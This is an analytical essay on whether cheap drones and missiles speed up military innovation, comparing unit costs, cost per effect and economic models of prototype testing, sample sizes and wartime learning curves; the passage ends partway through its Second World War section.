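# Cheap Drones and Missiles, Rapid Testing and the Economics of Military Innovation

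## The claim that cheap weapons speed up military innovation

From the 1970s onwards, the richest armed forces, especially those of the United States, bought guided weapons in small numbers and at high prices. Cheap ones came into heavy use in the 2020s. Russia and Ukraine have fired millions of one-way attack drones (uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves on their targets) at each other since 2022, and Iran launched thousands of them at American bases, Israel and other countries in 2026. Analysts disagree about whether cheap weapons do more damage for the money, and whether an army that can afford to use up weapons in trials improves them faster than an army that cannot.

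Price might matter because a tester can fire more of a cheaper weapon for the same money. Writing in Asia Times (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two scholars of military technology, put the price of a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, at $2 million. The Royal Australian Air Force gives $35,000 as the price of LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136. An FPV (first-person view) drone, a small short-range machine that a pilot steers through its camera's video feed, can cost a few hundred dollars. For the $20 million price of ten Tomahawks, a tester could fire about 570 LUCAS drones or, at $500 each, 40,000 FPV drones.

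People extend this arithmetic into a four-step argument: low unit cost allows more tests, more tests find better designs sooner, faster improvement helps attackers more than defenders, and arms races therefore speed up and autonomous weapons spread. This argument is a composite, since its best-known advocates each hold only some of the steps, and at least one of them has argued against another step.

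### What the weapons cost

The word "drone" covers machines with little in common. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) sorts them by how serious it is to lose one, on a scale from "attritable" (cheap, easy to replace and narrow in function) to "exquisite" (expensive and slow to replace). Austin Vernon, excerpted in Isegoria's *Drones are not a new category* (2025), says the FPV drone takes over the work of the attack helicopter, and the long-range one-way attack drone takes over that of the cruise missile. A class of weapons between those drones and the Tomahawk is now emerging. *The Age of Adaptability* (Clark and Little, 2025) points to the Barracuda, a family of cruise missiles from the American company Anduril with a unit cost under $200,000. In July 2026 the Pentagon sought similar long-range weapons for less than $250,000 each, ready to demonstrate within three months,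 according to *Pentagon calls for cheaper long-range strike weapons* (Peck, 2026).

| Class | Unit cost | Reach or use | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | A few hundred dollars, usually under $1,000 | About 20 km when a fibre-optic cable carries the signal | Asia Times; Isegoria |
| Interceptor drone | A few thousand dollars at most | Rams other drones or explodes near them | Isegoria |
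| Reusable bomber drone | About $10,000 | Drops small munitions, mostly at night | Isegoria |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | $20,000 to $50,000 | Up to 2,000 km | Horowitz and Kahn |
| Low-cost cruise missile | Under $200,000 | Built for mass production | Clark and Little |
| Long-range cruise missile | About $2 million | Faster and harder to shoot down than a drone | Asia Times |
| Interceptor missile | $125,000 (Coyote) to about $4 million (Patriot) | Destroys incoming drones or missiles | Horowitz and Kahn |

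These numbers are rough. Clark and Little price the drones that Yemen's Houthi movement fired at ships in the Red Sea at $2,000. In Lindsay's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz puts them at $20,000, perhaps $50,000. The estimates differ at least tenfold even for this closely watched campaign, which is a reason to distrust any argument that depends on an exact price.

All the figures in the table are unit costs, meaning the cost of making one more copy of a weapon, excluding development, launchers and crews. A commander cares more about cost per effect, which is the full cost of a weapon divided by the share of launches that achieve their purpose. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that the Shahed is so cheap that a success rate of 10 or 20 percent is financially sustainable. If unit cost is used in place of full cost, a $35,000 drone costs $350,000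 per success at a 10 percent success rate and $175,000 at 20 percent. A Tomahawk would cost $2 million per success even if every launch succeeded.

A Shahed hit does less damage than a Tomahawk hit, though. TWZ's *U.S. Needs To Be Building Tens Of Thousands Of Shahed-136 Clones* puts the Shahed's warhead at roughly 50 to 100 pounds, compared with 1,000 for the Tomahawk. If a sturdy target takes ten drone hits and only 10 percent of drones succeed, the drones cost $3.5 million and the cruise missile is cheaper. If one small warhead can wreck the target, such as a parked aircraft or a radar, the drone is much cheaper. Vernon puts the success rate of small drones at 10 to 50 percent, so a $500 FPV drone costs $1,000 to $5,000 per hit. He adds that many targets take several hits, but even then, destroying a vehicle this way costs very little.

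### Good value and fast learning are different claims

Most writing on cheap weapons is about their value. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, named the trend "precise mass", meaning the use of accurate weapons in large numbers because they are cheap. In his account, Second World War bombers dropped bombs in large numbers because fewer than one in five fell within 1,000 feet of the target. Precision guidance then let one aircraft do the work of a fleet, and the American military shrank as its weapons became more expensive. Now guidance technology is about fifty years old and widely available, commercial factories make the parts, and software does more of the flying, so a country or a well-organised militia can have both accuracy and numbers. Axios' *Cheap drones transform global battlefield* (2026) gives the popular version,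 in which any rebel group with cash and commercial components can wear down a superpower.

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel at the National Defense University, had made a similar case a decade earlier. In *The Future of Warfare*, Hammes (2014) contrasted "small, many, smart" weapons with "few and exquisite" ones. Rising prices had cut the US Air Force's purchase of F-22 fighters from a planned 750 to 187, and he expected cheap autonomous machines to overwhelm such small forces by number. The machines would not need to be reliable, since half a swarm might be enough. He offered the Tomahawk missile as the affordable alternative to a new bomber, at 4,000 missiles per aircraft, but twelve years later it is the standard example of a weapon that costs too much.

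Neither argument requires the weapons to change. An army could buy 50,000 identical drones, never alter one, and still get good value from them. Bryan Clark, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, and Greg Little argue instead that cheaper weapons are not enough, and that the American edge will have to come from "speed of learning". They would reverse the usual procurement priorities by requiring that a weapon reach the field within 12 to 18 months and that factories be able to make thousands, even if performance suffers at first, because later versions can recover it. An essay from the Hoover Institution takes up their point and argues that the advantage of cheap weapons lies in how quickly an army can field and modify them. CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* makes much the same argument about ground forces, which need to do more than outbuild the opponent.

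The two claims need different evidence. Cost per effect measures value, and the length of the test cycle measures learning. A test cycle runs from choosing a design change to having results that can guide the next one. A low price does not guarantee a short cycle, and the two can even conflict. TWZ, a defence news site, wants the United States to stockpile tens of thousands of drones in two standard designs, because standard designs are quick to build and easy to maintain. But many of the drones in a large stockpile would have been built before the latest lesson was learned. TWZ proposes keeping the airframe unchanged and updating what goes inside it, which might work when the lesson concerns a sensor or an antenna but would not when it concerns speed.

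### Does a low price bring more tests?

The claim that cheap weapons speed up military innovation seems almost true by definition, and Hammes gives a good example. In 2003 a hobbyist wanted to fly a model aircraft across the Atlantic. His balsa and plywood models were so cheap that he built 23, and the third he launched flew autonomously from Newfoundland to the planned landing point in Ireland.

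The main doubt about this claim is that the price of weapons is not what holds armies back. *The Quick and the Dead* (Clark, Crone and Patt, 2026) attributes slow American adaptation to institutions: classification reviews add weeks, moving money between budgets adds months, and formal approvals add years. A cheaper drone does not shorten any of these delays. For example, the LUCAS drone costs $35,000 and its designers had a working Iranian model to copy, yet it took eighteen months to pass through the Pentagon's acquisition process, which Horowitz and Kahn consider fast.

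The weapon is also only part of the cost of a test, which needs a range, instruments and staff. If those came to $100,000 a shot (an invented figure), a Tomahawk test would cost $2.1 million and a LUCAS test $135,000, so the Tomahawk test would cost about 16 times as much, rather than 57 times. For an FPV drone, the weapon would be a very small part of the total. Clark and Little, who support the claim, also say that simulation can replace months of physical testing. To the extent that it can, the price of a live shot matters less for everybody.

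### Do more tests find better designs sooner?

TWZ makes the plainest case that cheap weapons speed up military innovation. It reports that Russia has steadily evolved its versions of the Shahed in a "low-cost and high-risk, rapid iterative manner", without years of development. Vernon likewise expects the paths with faster iteration to win. Models of testing address how much each extra test should add.

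Sceptics reply that testing cannot make a cheap weapon perform better than its price allows. *The Drone Revolution?* (2022), from the naval warfare blog Naval Gazing, lists what a drone would need to take over an F-35 fighter's strikes on fixed targets: a payload of at least 500 pounds, a range of a couple of hundred miles, enough speed to be hard to shoot down, and guidance that works at night, in bad weather and against countermeasures. Each requirement adds cost, and a drone that met them all would be a cruise missile. On this view, repeated testing can improve a slow propeller drone but cannot give it these capabilities. A 2023 postscript concedes that the post underrated what drones could do for ground troops, but keeps the argument for naval and air warfare. That distinction seems right, because a cheap design can become good at a less demanding job, such as attacking a single vehicle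 a few kilometres away.

Small attack drones may also be improving quickly because the technology is young, not only because testing is cheap. Hammes observed in 2014 that a mature technology costs much more to improve than a young one, and used battleships and naval aircraft between the world wars as his example. Some of the drones' rapid progress would probably have happened even if testing had been expensive, and progress should slow as the easy improvements run out.

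Clark argues in JED's *How Adaptation Defines Modern Military Competition* (2026) that meaningful adaptation happens only through real interaction with a thinking opponent. Tests on a range can show that an engine fails in the cold, but they are a poor guide to how an enemy will respond to the new engine next month. If Clark is right, cheap weapons speed up learning mostly for armies in contact with an enemy, and much less for armies preparing in peacetime.

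### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Horowitz and Kahn's argument is supported by the prices. Defenders have fired $4 million Patriot interceptors at $35,000 drones, and Horowitz and Kahn estimate that air defence often costs five to a hundred times as much as the weapon it stops. But this is again an argument about value. The cost of learning depends on which interceptor the defender is trying to improve. Ten test firings of a Patriot missile use up $40 million worth of interceptors. The American rocket-motor maker X-Bow unveiled an interceptor called the Buckler in July 2026, and *X-Bow out to tackle cost quandary with sub-$100,000 drone interceptor* (Simkins, 2026) puts its price under $100,000, so ten firings would use up less than $1 million. By early December the Buckler had completed three flights in its second test campaign. *X-Bow's Buckler interceptor completes three test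 flights* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that the company will use the data to shape its next counter-drone system, which is the same method the attackers use. With interceptor drones at a few thousand dollars, a defender can test more cheaply than the maker of the Shahed, and Vernon expects the value of slow one-way drones to plummet once opponents adapt.

Hammes himself doubts this link. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) argues that cheap sensors and drones make movement dangerous, and that an army trying to take ground has to move while its opponent can hide and wait. He said in an interview in *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (Outzen, 2024) that drones had greatly strengthened defence at the tactical level, while long-range strike had strengthened offence at higher levels. Part of the difficulty is that "attacker" can mean either the side firing a weapon or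 the side trying to take ground. An FPV drone that stops an advancing tank attacks the tank to defend a trench. A weapon can therefore help whoever fires it and still make conquest harder, so its effect on the balance between offence and defence has to be argued separately.

### Do arms races speed up and autonomous weapons spread?

Cheap designs are easy to copy. Iran loosely copied the Shahed from Israeli drones, Russia built its own version, and the United States made another by reverse engineering. Horowitz remarks in the Lindsay interview that being first with a weapon brings the most benefit when unit costs are high and the technology has no commercial market, as with stealth aircraft. Cheap drones made from commercial parts are nearly the opposite, so a lead in them should be short. Short leads could make rivals race harder or give them less reason to race, and price alone doesn't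 determine which.

The word "autonomy" covers several degrees of independence from human control. A person steers a remotely controlled weapon all the way to impact. Most FPV drones work this way, and they depend on a continuous link that an enemy can jam. A Shahed needs no pilot because it navigates to a location its operators set before launch. A weapon with terminal guidance steers itself in the last part of its flight towards a target, which a human may have chosen, so jamming at close range no longer protects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than cheap drones: in 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo when its sensors detect the kind of target it was set for.

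Horowitz also distinguishes between a human who is responsible for the decision to use force and a human who supervises the weapon until it strikes. He is confident that the United States will keep humans responsible for the decision. He thinks jamming makes more autonomous weapons almost inevitable, and he worries that autocratic governments will have more reason to cut humans out because they trust their own people less. Hammes adds that an army launching tens of thousands of drones a month increasingly needs drones that guide themselves.

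Cheap testing plays little part in either explanation. Jamming would push armies towards autonomy even if every trial were expensive, and low prices lead to large numbers of weapons whether or not the designs improve. But Vernon notes that low-cost aircraft let both software and human pilots train constantly on real machines instead of simulators. If that training is what makes the software good enough to trust with a target, the price of a test affects how fast autonomous weapons spread. Otherwise, they could spread just as widely without cheap testing.

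## Economic and statistical models of cheap testing

In the 1950s, when the US Air Force was buying aircraft that rarely turned out as planned, economists began working out what an extra test is worth. At RAND, a research corporation that advised the Air Force, Burton Klein and his colleagues studied about fifty military development projects. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962) describes six fighters. Four ended up with a different engine than planned, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three ended up in a different role. Klein contrasted this with bridge building, where engineers mostly apply what they already know. The developers of a fighter have to find out which designs are good, and they can rarely do so by calculation. If modest early testing would show which design is better, it is a mistake to commit to one at the start.

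### Several prototypes at once

Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, expressed this idea mathematically in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959). He recommended developing competing designs side by side when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, the best design was unclear, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. His point about prototype cost is an early version of today's case for cheap weapons.

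*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full Nelson's best-known example, from 1961, which concerns a new fighter. Building and flying one prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that the prototype turns out well, and finishing the aircraft then takes another $50 million and 20 months. If it turns out badly, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $10 million plus 0.4 × $50 million plus 0.6 × $100 million, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both turn out badly is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The expected cost falls to $88 million, and the expected development time falls by seven months. A third prototype raises the expected cost but saves another four months. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to have the fighter a month earlier, which makes three prototypes the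 best choice.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The last row shows the reply of F. M. Scherer, an economist who began his career studying weapons programmes. Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype and paying for another only if the first turned out badly. With up to three tries, this is cheaper than any of the parallel plans but slower. It saves the Air Force $10.4 million compared with building three at once but takes 19 months longer, so the Air Force should choose it only if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about $540,000.

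Cheap prototypes remove most of the reason to build them one at a time. If a prototype cost $100,000 instead of $10 million, building up to three in turn rather than all at once would save only about $104,000, and hardly anyone would accept a 19-month delay for that. At the dollar value Nelson put on a month, the best plan would become 12 prototypes at once, with an expected cost of about $51 million and an expected time of 40 months. A hundredfold fall in the price of a prototype would quadruple the number built and save a lot of money, but the fighter would arrive only about six months sooner than under Nelson's best plan. The 40 months consist of 20 to build and fly the prototypes and 20 to finish the aircraft, and cheaper prototypes shorten neither stage.

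Testers can also mix the two approaches by running trials in rounds. Scherer calculated the best plans for projects that each had a 1 percent chance of success. Splitting the trials into two rounds, and running the second only if the first failed, was much more profitable than running them all at once. A third or fourth round added little profit.

### Batches of tests and the cost of waiting

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) works out how many designs to test in each round. In the simplest version of the model, a tester has N designs, each equally likely to be the single best one, and a test shows for certain whether a design is the best. Each test costs c, and each round adds a delay cost of d, however many tests it contains. The tester runs one batch of tests per round and stops after the batch that contains the best design.

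To find the best batch sizes, suppose the tester moves one design from a batch of size a to the next batch, of size b. If the winner is among the rest of the earlier batch, which has a probability of about a/N, the tester never has to test the moved design and saves c. If the moved design is the winner, which has a probability of 1/N, the tester has to run another round, which adds b tests and a delay costing d. The expected saving, ac/N, equals the expected loss, (bc + d)/N, when a − b = d/c. Each batch should therefore contain d/c fewer designs than the one before it, until the designs run out.

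Suppose there are 75 designs, each test costs $2 million, and each test cycle costs $10 million in delay. The ratio of delay cost to test cost, d/c, is then 5, and the batches should contain 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 designs. The tester will probably find the winner before testing every design. On average the search takes about 47 tests over 2.3 cycles and costs $117 million, with $93 million for tests and $23 million for delay.

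If a test costs $20,000, d/c is 500, which is more than the number of designs, so there should be no second batch. The tester tries all 75 at once for $1.5 million and waits one cycle at a cost of $10 million, for a total of $11.5 million. Most of the tests go to losing designs, but testing in smaller batches to avoid this would add more in delay costs than it saved on tests.

Testing every design at once is the right plan if a test costs less than a 75th of a cycle, or about $133,000, because holding back a single design saves one test almost every time but causes an extra cycle one time in 75. Below this threshold, a further fall in price cannot change the plan, since every design is already tested in the first round. Price still affects the total bill just below the threshold, where 75 tests cost about as much as a cycle of delay, but it has little effect at $20,000 a test. Cutting the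 price from $20,000 to $2,000 would save $1.35 million, whereas halving the length of the cycle would save $5 million if the cost of delay falls in proportion.

The table shows how the model's expected cost of finding the best of the 75 designs changes when testing becomes both cheaper and faster. The cost of a cycle falls from $10 million to $100,000, and the cycle becomes a hundred times shorter. If the longer cycle takes a month, the shorter one takes about seven hours, which is plausible for a software change but not for a new engine.

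| | Long cycle ($10 million) | Short cycle ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million a test | $117 million | About $80 million |
| $20,000 a test | $11.5 million | $1.2 million |

A faster cycle saves little for someone testing expensive missiles, because the missiles make up most of the bill. For someone testing cheap drones, it cuts the bill by another 90 percent. When tests are cheap and the cycle is long, the best plan is to test everything in one batch. When the cycle is short, the best plan is again five batches, because waiting for results adds so little to the bill. Loch and colleagues give examples from civilian industry. When new laboratory methods made chemical compounds cheaper to make and test, drug companies went from trying five or ten at a time to trying hundreds or thousands. Car makers gained mostly in speed, because computer simulation cut the wait for a result to almost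 nothing, which favours running quick tests one after another.

An army's loss from a cycle of delay is much harder to estimate than the price of a drone. It depends on what the better weapon would have achieved in the meantime and how soon the enemy will counter it. In peacetime the loss may be close to zero. The threshold then also falls towards zero, and a patient tester has reason to use even cheap drones sparingly.

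Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful when the product is a weapon. The first is that a failed test rules out only the design tested. Real failures often suggest what to try next, and Loch and colleagues note that this favours testing in sequence. They compare the designer to someone searching a landscape for its highest point. On a single smooth hill, each test shows which way is up, so a few tests in sequence find the top. On flat ground with one hidden peak, a failed test doesn't show where to look next, so the searcher may as well try many places at once.

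The second assumption is that the tester can list the designs in advance and that the list is short. Weapons have many parts, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a drone has three parts with ten options each. If engineers can judge each part separately, they need only 30 tests, which cost $600,000 at $20,000 per drone. If they can judge only the complete drone, they need to test 1,000 combinations, which costs $20 million. Loch and colleagues prove more generally that expected testing costs grow slowly with the number of parts in a modular design and exponentially in an integrated one. This supports TWZ's proposal to keep a drone's airframe fixed and update what goes inside it. But Klein's cases show the limits of this approach. A guidance system expected to weigh 300 pounds might end up weighing four times as much, which would force changes in the rest of the weapon.

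### How much better the best variant gets

Cheaper tests might also justify testing more often or trying more variants. *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001) addresses how often to test a product while it is still changing. Frequent tests find problems early, when they are cheaper to fix, but each test costs money. In a simple form of the model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of a test.

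A rough derivation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that late discovery of problems would cost A, that n tests spread over the project reduce this loss to A/n, and that each test costs c. The total cost is A/n plus nc, which is lowest when n is the square root of A/c. If A is $200 million, the project should have 10 tests when each costs $2 million, and 100 when each costs $20,000. Making tests 100 times cheaper therefore justifies running 10 times as many. Total spending on tests falls from $20 million to $2 million, as do the losses from late discovery.

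Trying more variants brings quickly diminishing gains if their quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). On average, the best of 10 random variants is 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Suppose that variants of a $20,000 drone have an average range of 1,000 km with a standard deviation of 50 km, and that one flight measures a variant's range exactly. Ten variants cost $200,000, and the best should fly about 1,077 km. Spending $2 million on 100 variants raises this to 1,125 km. Spending $20 million on 1,000 variants raises it to 1,162 km, so the additional $18 million adds 37 km.

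Designers can gain much more if they build on each success. Suppose they test ten variants, keep the best, make ten new variants of it, and repeat until they have tested 100. If each new generation varies as much as the first, every round adds about 1.5 standard deviations, and ten rounds add 15. Testing 100 variants all at once would add only 2.5. The assumption of constant variation is generous, since improvements run out and physics sets limits, but even a fraction of this advantage would be large. This is probably the best theoretical argument for fast iteration. The gain depends much more on the number of rounds than on the number of tests. An army that can afford 100 cheap drones but needs six months to learn from each batch would take five years to complete ten rounds.

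Buying more variants makes more sense when a few of them are worth far more than the rest. Scherer and a colleague had found that the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in between 48 and 93 percent of the profits in their samples. To see what this implies for testing, Scherer simulated a game of darts. Each board had 100 squares with prizes drawn from a very skewed distribution. Half the prizes were worth less than about $1,000, but the best prize on a board averaged $334,532. The player threw at random and paid for each throw, and a second hit on the same square earned nothing. Averaged over 40 boards, the player did best with about 20 throws when a throw cost $8,000 and with 50 when it cost $6,000. At $4,000 or less, the best number was at least 100, the most that Scherer tried. The exact numbers are erratic because a few huge prizes dominate the results, but cheaper throws clearly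 justified making many more of them.

There are loose parallels in history. Thomas Edison reportedly tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp, and each cost little to try. Officials in the American atomic bomb programme began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and expected each to cost about $100 million.

Scherer's game overstates the case for many trials in one respect, because the player keeps every prize. A drug company can sell every drug that works, but an army gains less from its second-best drone, since it will mostly want to build the best one. It is unclear how skewed the payoffs from weapon variants are. The results of small adjustments to a propeller or an antenna probably follow something like a normal distribution, with many slightly better and many slightly worse. A change that makes jamming useless, such as steering a drone through a fibre-optic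 cable, looks more like one of Scherer's big prizes. Cheap testing is worth most to an army that is looking for such changes and doesn't know where they will come from.

### How many firings each variant needs

So far each variant has needed only one test. That is reasonable for a property like range, which an engineer can measure in a single flight. But reliability and hit rate are probabilities, and one firing is very weak evidence about a probability.

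The cheapest useful demonstration of reliability is a run of successes without a failure. In the standard example, given by the engineering site Accendo Reliability, a tester needs 22 successes in a row to show with 90 percent confidence that a product is at least 90 percent reliable. A product that is exactly 90 percent reliable would have a 0.9^22 chance of passing all 22 trials, or just under 10 percent, and a worse product would be even less likely to pass. The 22 firings would use up $440,000 worth of long-range drones at $20,000 each, the bottom of their price range, or $44 million worth of missiles at $2 million each.

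Good weapons often fail this demonstration too. A drone that is 90 percent reliable will fail it nine times in ten, and one that is 98 percent reliable will fail it more than a third of the time. After a failure, the tester can't simply adjust the confidence level and carry on. A maker of cheap drones can fix the fault and test another 22, but a missile maker would find it hard to justify starting again at $44 million an attempt.

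Comparing two variants takes far more firings. Suppose one variant hits 30 percent of the time and a new one hits 40 percent, a substantial improvement. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one), the tester needs about 350 firings of each variant.

| Question | Firings | Drones at $20,000 | Missiles at $2 million |
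|---|---|---|---|
| Is reliability at least 90 percent? | 22 without a failure | $440,000 | $44 million |
| Does a new variant hit 60 percent of the time instead of 30? | About 42 of each | $1.7 million | $168 million |
| Does it hit 40 percent of the time instead of 30? | About 350 of each | $14 million | $1.4 billion |

No missile programme would spend $1.4 billion on this comparison, so a low unit cost makes possible a test that was out of the question before. The table also shows why testing gives slower returns as a weapon matures. The number of firings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many. When a kind of weapon is new, a good idea might double the hit rate, and a few dozen firings are enough to detect that. Later improvements are smaller, so they cost much more to confirm.

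Testers can learn more from each firing by measuring more than success or failure. IDA (2013), a briefing from a research institute that works for the Pentagon, shows that pass-or-fail results give a precise hit rate only after many firings. If a weapon hits half the time, ten firings give its hit rate to within 26 percentage points either way, a hundred to within 8, and 500 to within about 4. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, therefore favors continuous measures, which almost always need smaller samples. In the comparison of 30 and 40 percent hit rates, testers would need about 210 firings of each variant instead of 350 if they recorded a normally distributed score for each firing and counted a hit whenever the score passed a certain level.

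Accepting weaker evidence saves more money. An army choosing a variant for next month's production doesn't need to be sure that the new one is better. With 50 firings of each, it would pick the 40 percent variant over the 30 percent one about 85 percent of the time, for $2 million instead of $14 million. With 20 firings of each, it would choose correctly about 75 percent of the time.

Internet companies face the same choice when they test product changes on their users. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, studied it at Netflix, where most experiments aim to improve a metric such as subscriber retention. They treat the pool of users as a fixed resource to be divided among ideas, much as a stock of drones might be divided among variants. Earlier work they build on found that a company should spread its users thinly over many small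 experiments if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, but put everyone into one experiment if big wins are very rare and the pool is small. For Netflix's programmes, they concluded that the company should test many more ideas with fewer users each, and accept weaker evidence than the customary 5 percent significance level requires. In the special case where the effects of ideas are normally distributed around zero, the company should adopt any change that performs better in its test, however slightly.

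That conclusion assumes that testing and switching cost nothing, and Sudijono and colleagues say that costs complicate it. Switching costs more for a weapon than for a website, because crews have to learn the new variant and the factory loses some of the savings from making many copies of one design. Incentives also matter. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (November 2026) studies companies whose staff propose experiments and gain from a launch, a problem that most of this literature leaves out. The paper is about product teams, but a drone manufacturer that profits when the army adopts its new variant has the same reason to welcome a low standard of proof.

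The number of firings also changes the threshold from the batch model. A "test" in that model settles whether a design is the best one, which for a hit rate may take dozens of firings. If judging a variant takes 50 firings, the threshold of $133,000 per variant becomes about $2,700 per firing. An FPV drone at $500 is still well below that, and the search through 75 variants would cost about $12 million, nearly all of it from delay. A long-range drone at $20,000 is now far above the threshold, because judging one variant takes $1 million worth of drones. The tester should go back to working in batches, and the search would cost about $69 million. With $2 million missiles, it would cost around $4 billion. Unit cost therefore stops mattering for the smallest drones, but it still matters a good deal for a Shahed or a LUCAS when the aim is to improve a hit rate rather than something that one flight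 can measure.

### Ranges, crews and unrealistic tests

These prices cover only the weapon, not the range, instruments or staff. The most detailed figures for the full cost of testing are old. In *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004) collected the actual spending of American programmes, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. Testing averaged 21 percent of development costs for aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. These shares had stayed roughly the same since the early 1970s despite better instruments and much more simulation, probably because the weapons had become more complex.

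Fox and colleagues fitted an equation to the total cost of development testing for ten missile programmes. In 2001 dollars, the estimated cost was $15.3 million, plus about 7 cents for every dollar the contractor spent on the rest of development, plus $1.4 million for each guided launch. By this equation, a missile with $500 million of other development costs and 20 guided launches would need about $79 million of testing. The launches account for $28 million of that, so testing would still cost $51 million if they were free. The true cost was higher, because the study left out what the government paid directly to build and maintain its test ranges.

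Ten programmes are a small sample, and an equation fitted to missiles can't be expected to hold for a $500 drone. A few people can test an FPV drone over a field, but a drone that flies 1,000 km needs a long stretch of closed airspace and a way to track it, much as a cruise missile does. If each launch of such a drone cost anything like $1.4 million, even one launch per variant would cost about ten times the $133,000 threshold, and the price of the drone would make almost no difference.

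Testers pay some of these costs once per visit to the range, however many weapons they fire. In the batch model, such costs have exactly the same effect as delay. They make it better to bring many variants on one visit, as happens when an armed force invites many manufacturers to the same trial. They also offset part of the gain from a shorter cycle, because a team that visits the range ten times as often pays them ten times as often. Fox and colleagues found the same pattern in aircraft testing, where staff and equipment costs continued whether or not anyone flew. Some contractors also complained of delays at government ranges, which interviewees attributed partly to chronic staff shortages.

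The launch counts in the study partly support the idea that cheaper weapons get more tests. During development, testers launched the JDAM, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, 170 times and the SLAM-ER, a cruise missile, 8 times. But the SLAM-ER was a modification of an existing missile, and testers launched the AMRAAM, a new and complicated air-to-air missile, 86 times. The amount of new design in a weapon seems to have affected the number of launches at least as much as its cost did.

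Simulation is the obvious way to avoid the expense of ranges, and Clark and Little expect a lot from it. Fox and colleagues were more cautious. They found that simulation had reduced the risk of live tests in every programme they looked at, and often their duration, but that in many programmes the models were not good enough to skip live testing with confidence. The models have surely improved in the two decades since, but checking them still takes live tests. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) describes a case in which the US Navy had four live tests with which to check a simulation of its ships' defence against cruise missiles. The Navy uses simulation because cost and safety limit the number of live tests and because some enemy missiles are not available on test ranges.

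Cheaper weapons would allow more than four tests, but they would not make the range more like a war. Klein found in the 1950s that the conditions in which new equipment had to operate almost always differed from the ones its designers had assumed. Loch and colleagues model unreliable tests as ones that sometimes give the wrong answer at random, and show that the tester should then try more designs at once. Repeating a test reduces random errors, but it does not correct an unrealistic test, which is wrong in the same direction every time. For example, if one drone variant hits more often on a range without jamming and another hits more often under jamming, 350 firings of each on that range will give the army very strong evidence for the wrong drone. Thomke and Bell similarly recommend many crude tests only if each finds problems independently of the others.

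## Mass-produced munitions in the Second World War

The Second World War offers evidence about two kinds of learning, because factories built weapons by the tens of thousands and armed forces used them in combat, under realistic conditions that a test range lacks. Manufacturers learned to build the same weapon with less labour, and armed forces learned from combat what they needed to change. The two conflict because altering a design to improve a weapon interrupts the repetition that lowers its production cost.

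### The learning curve

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, wrote in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a regular percentage each time the number built doubled. Economists call this pattern the learning curve. If the first copy of a weapon costs c₁, the nth copy costs

c(n) = c₁ × n^(−b)

where b sets how fast costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32 the multiplier is 0.8, a fall of 20 percent, which is about what Wright found. If the 1,000th copy of a drone costs $25,000, the 2,000th should cost $20,000 and the 4,000th $16,000. The first of these savings takes 1,000 more drones and the second takes 2,000, so a factory working at a steady rate sees its costs fall more and more slowly.

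The pattern doesn't prove that making more of something lowers its cost. Lower costs may instead raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. Output also tends to grow by a steady percentage each year. When it does, experience and calendar time rise together, and nobody can tell the effect of learning from that of general technical progress.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American war production to study how experience affects costs. Wartime demand depended on the fighting and hardly at all on price, so falling prices can explain little of the growth in output. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output also rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so the effect of experience can be separated from the effect of time. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400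 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling.

A 2020 working-paper version models the monthly percentage fall in cost as a fixed trend plus a multiple of the percentage growth in experience, meaning the number of copies made so far. In the labour data, hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6 percent a month while experience grew by 20.1 percent. The estimated multiple was 0.217, so experience accounts for about 4.4 percentage points of the fall and the trend for the other 2.2.

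| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling, trend removed | Trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series, mostly aircraft plants | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 munitions | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, War Department branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

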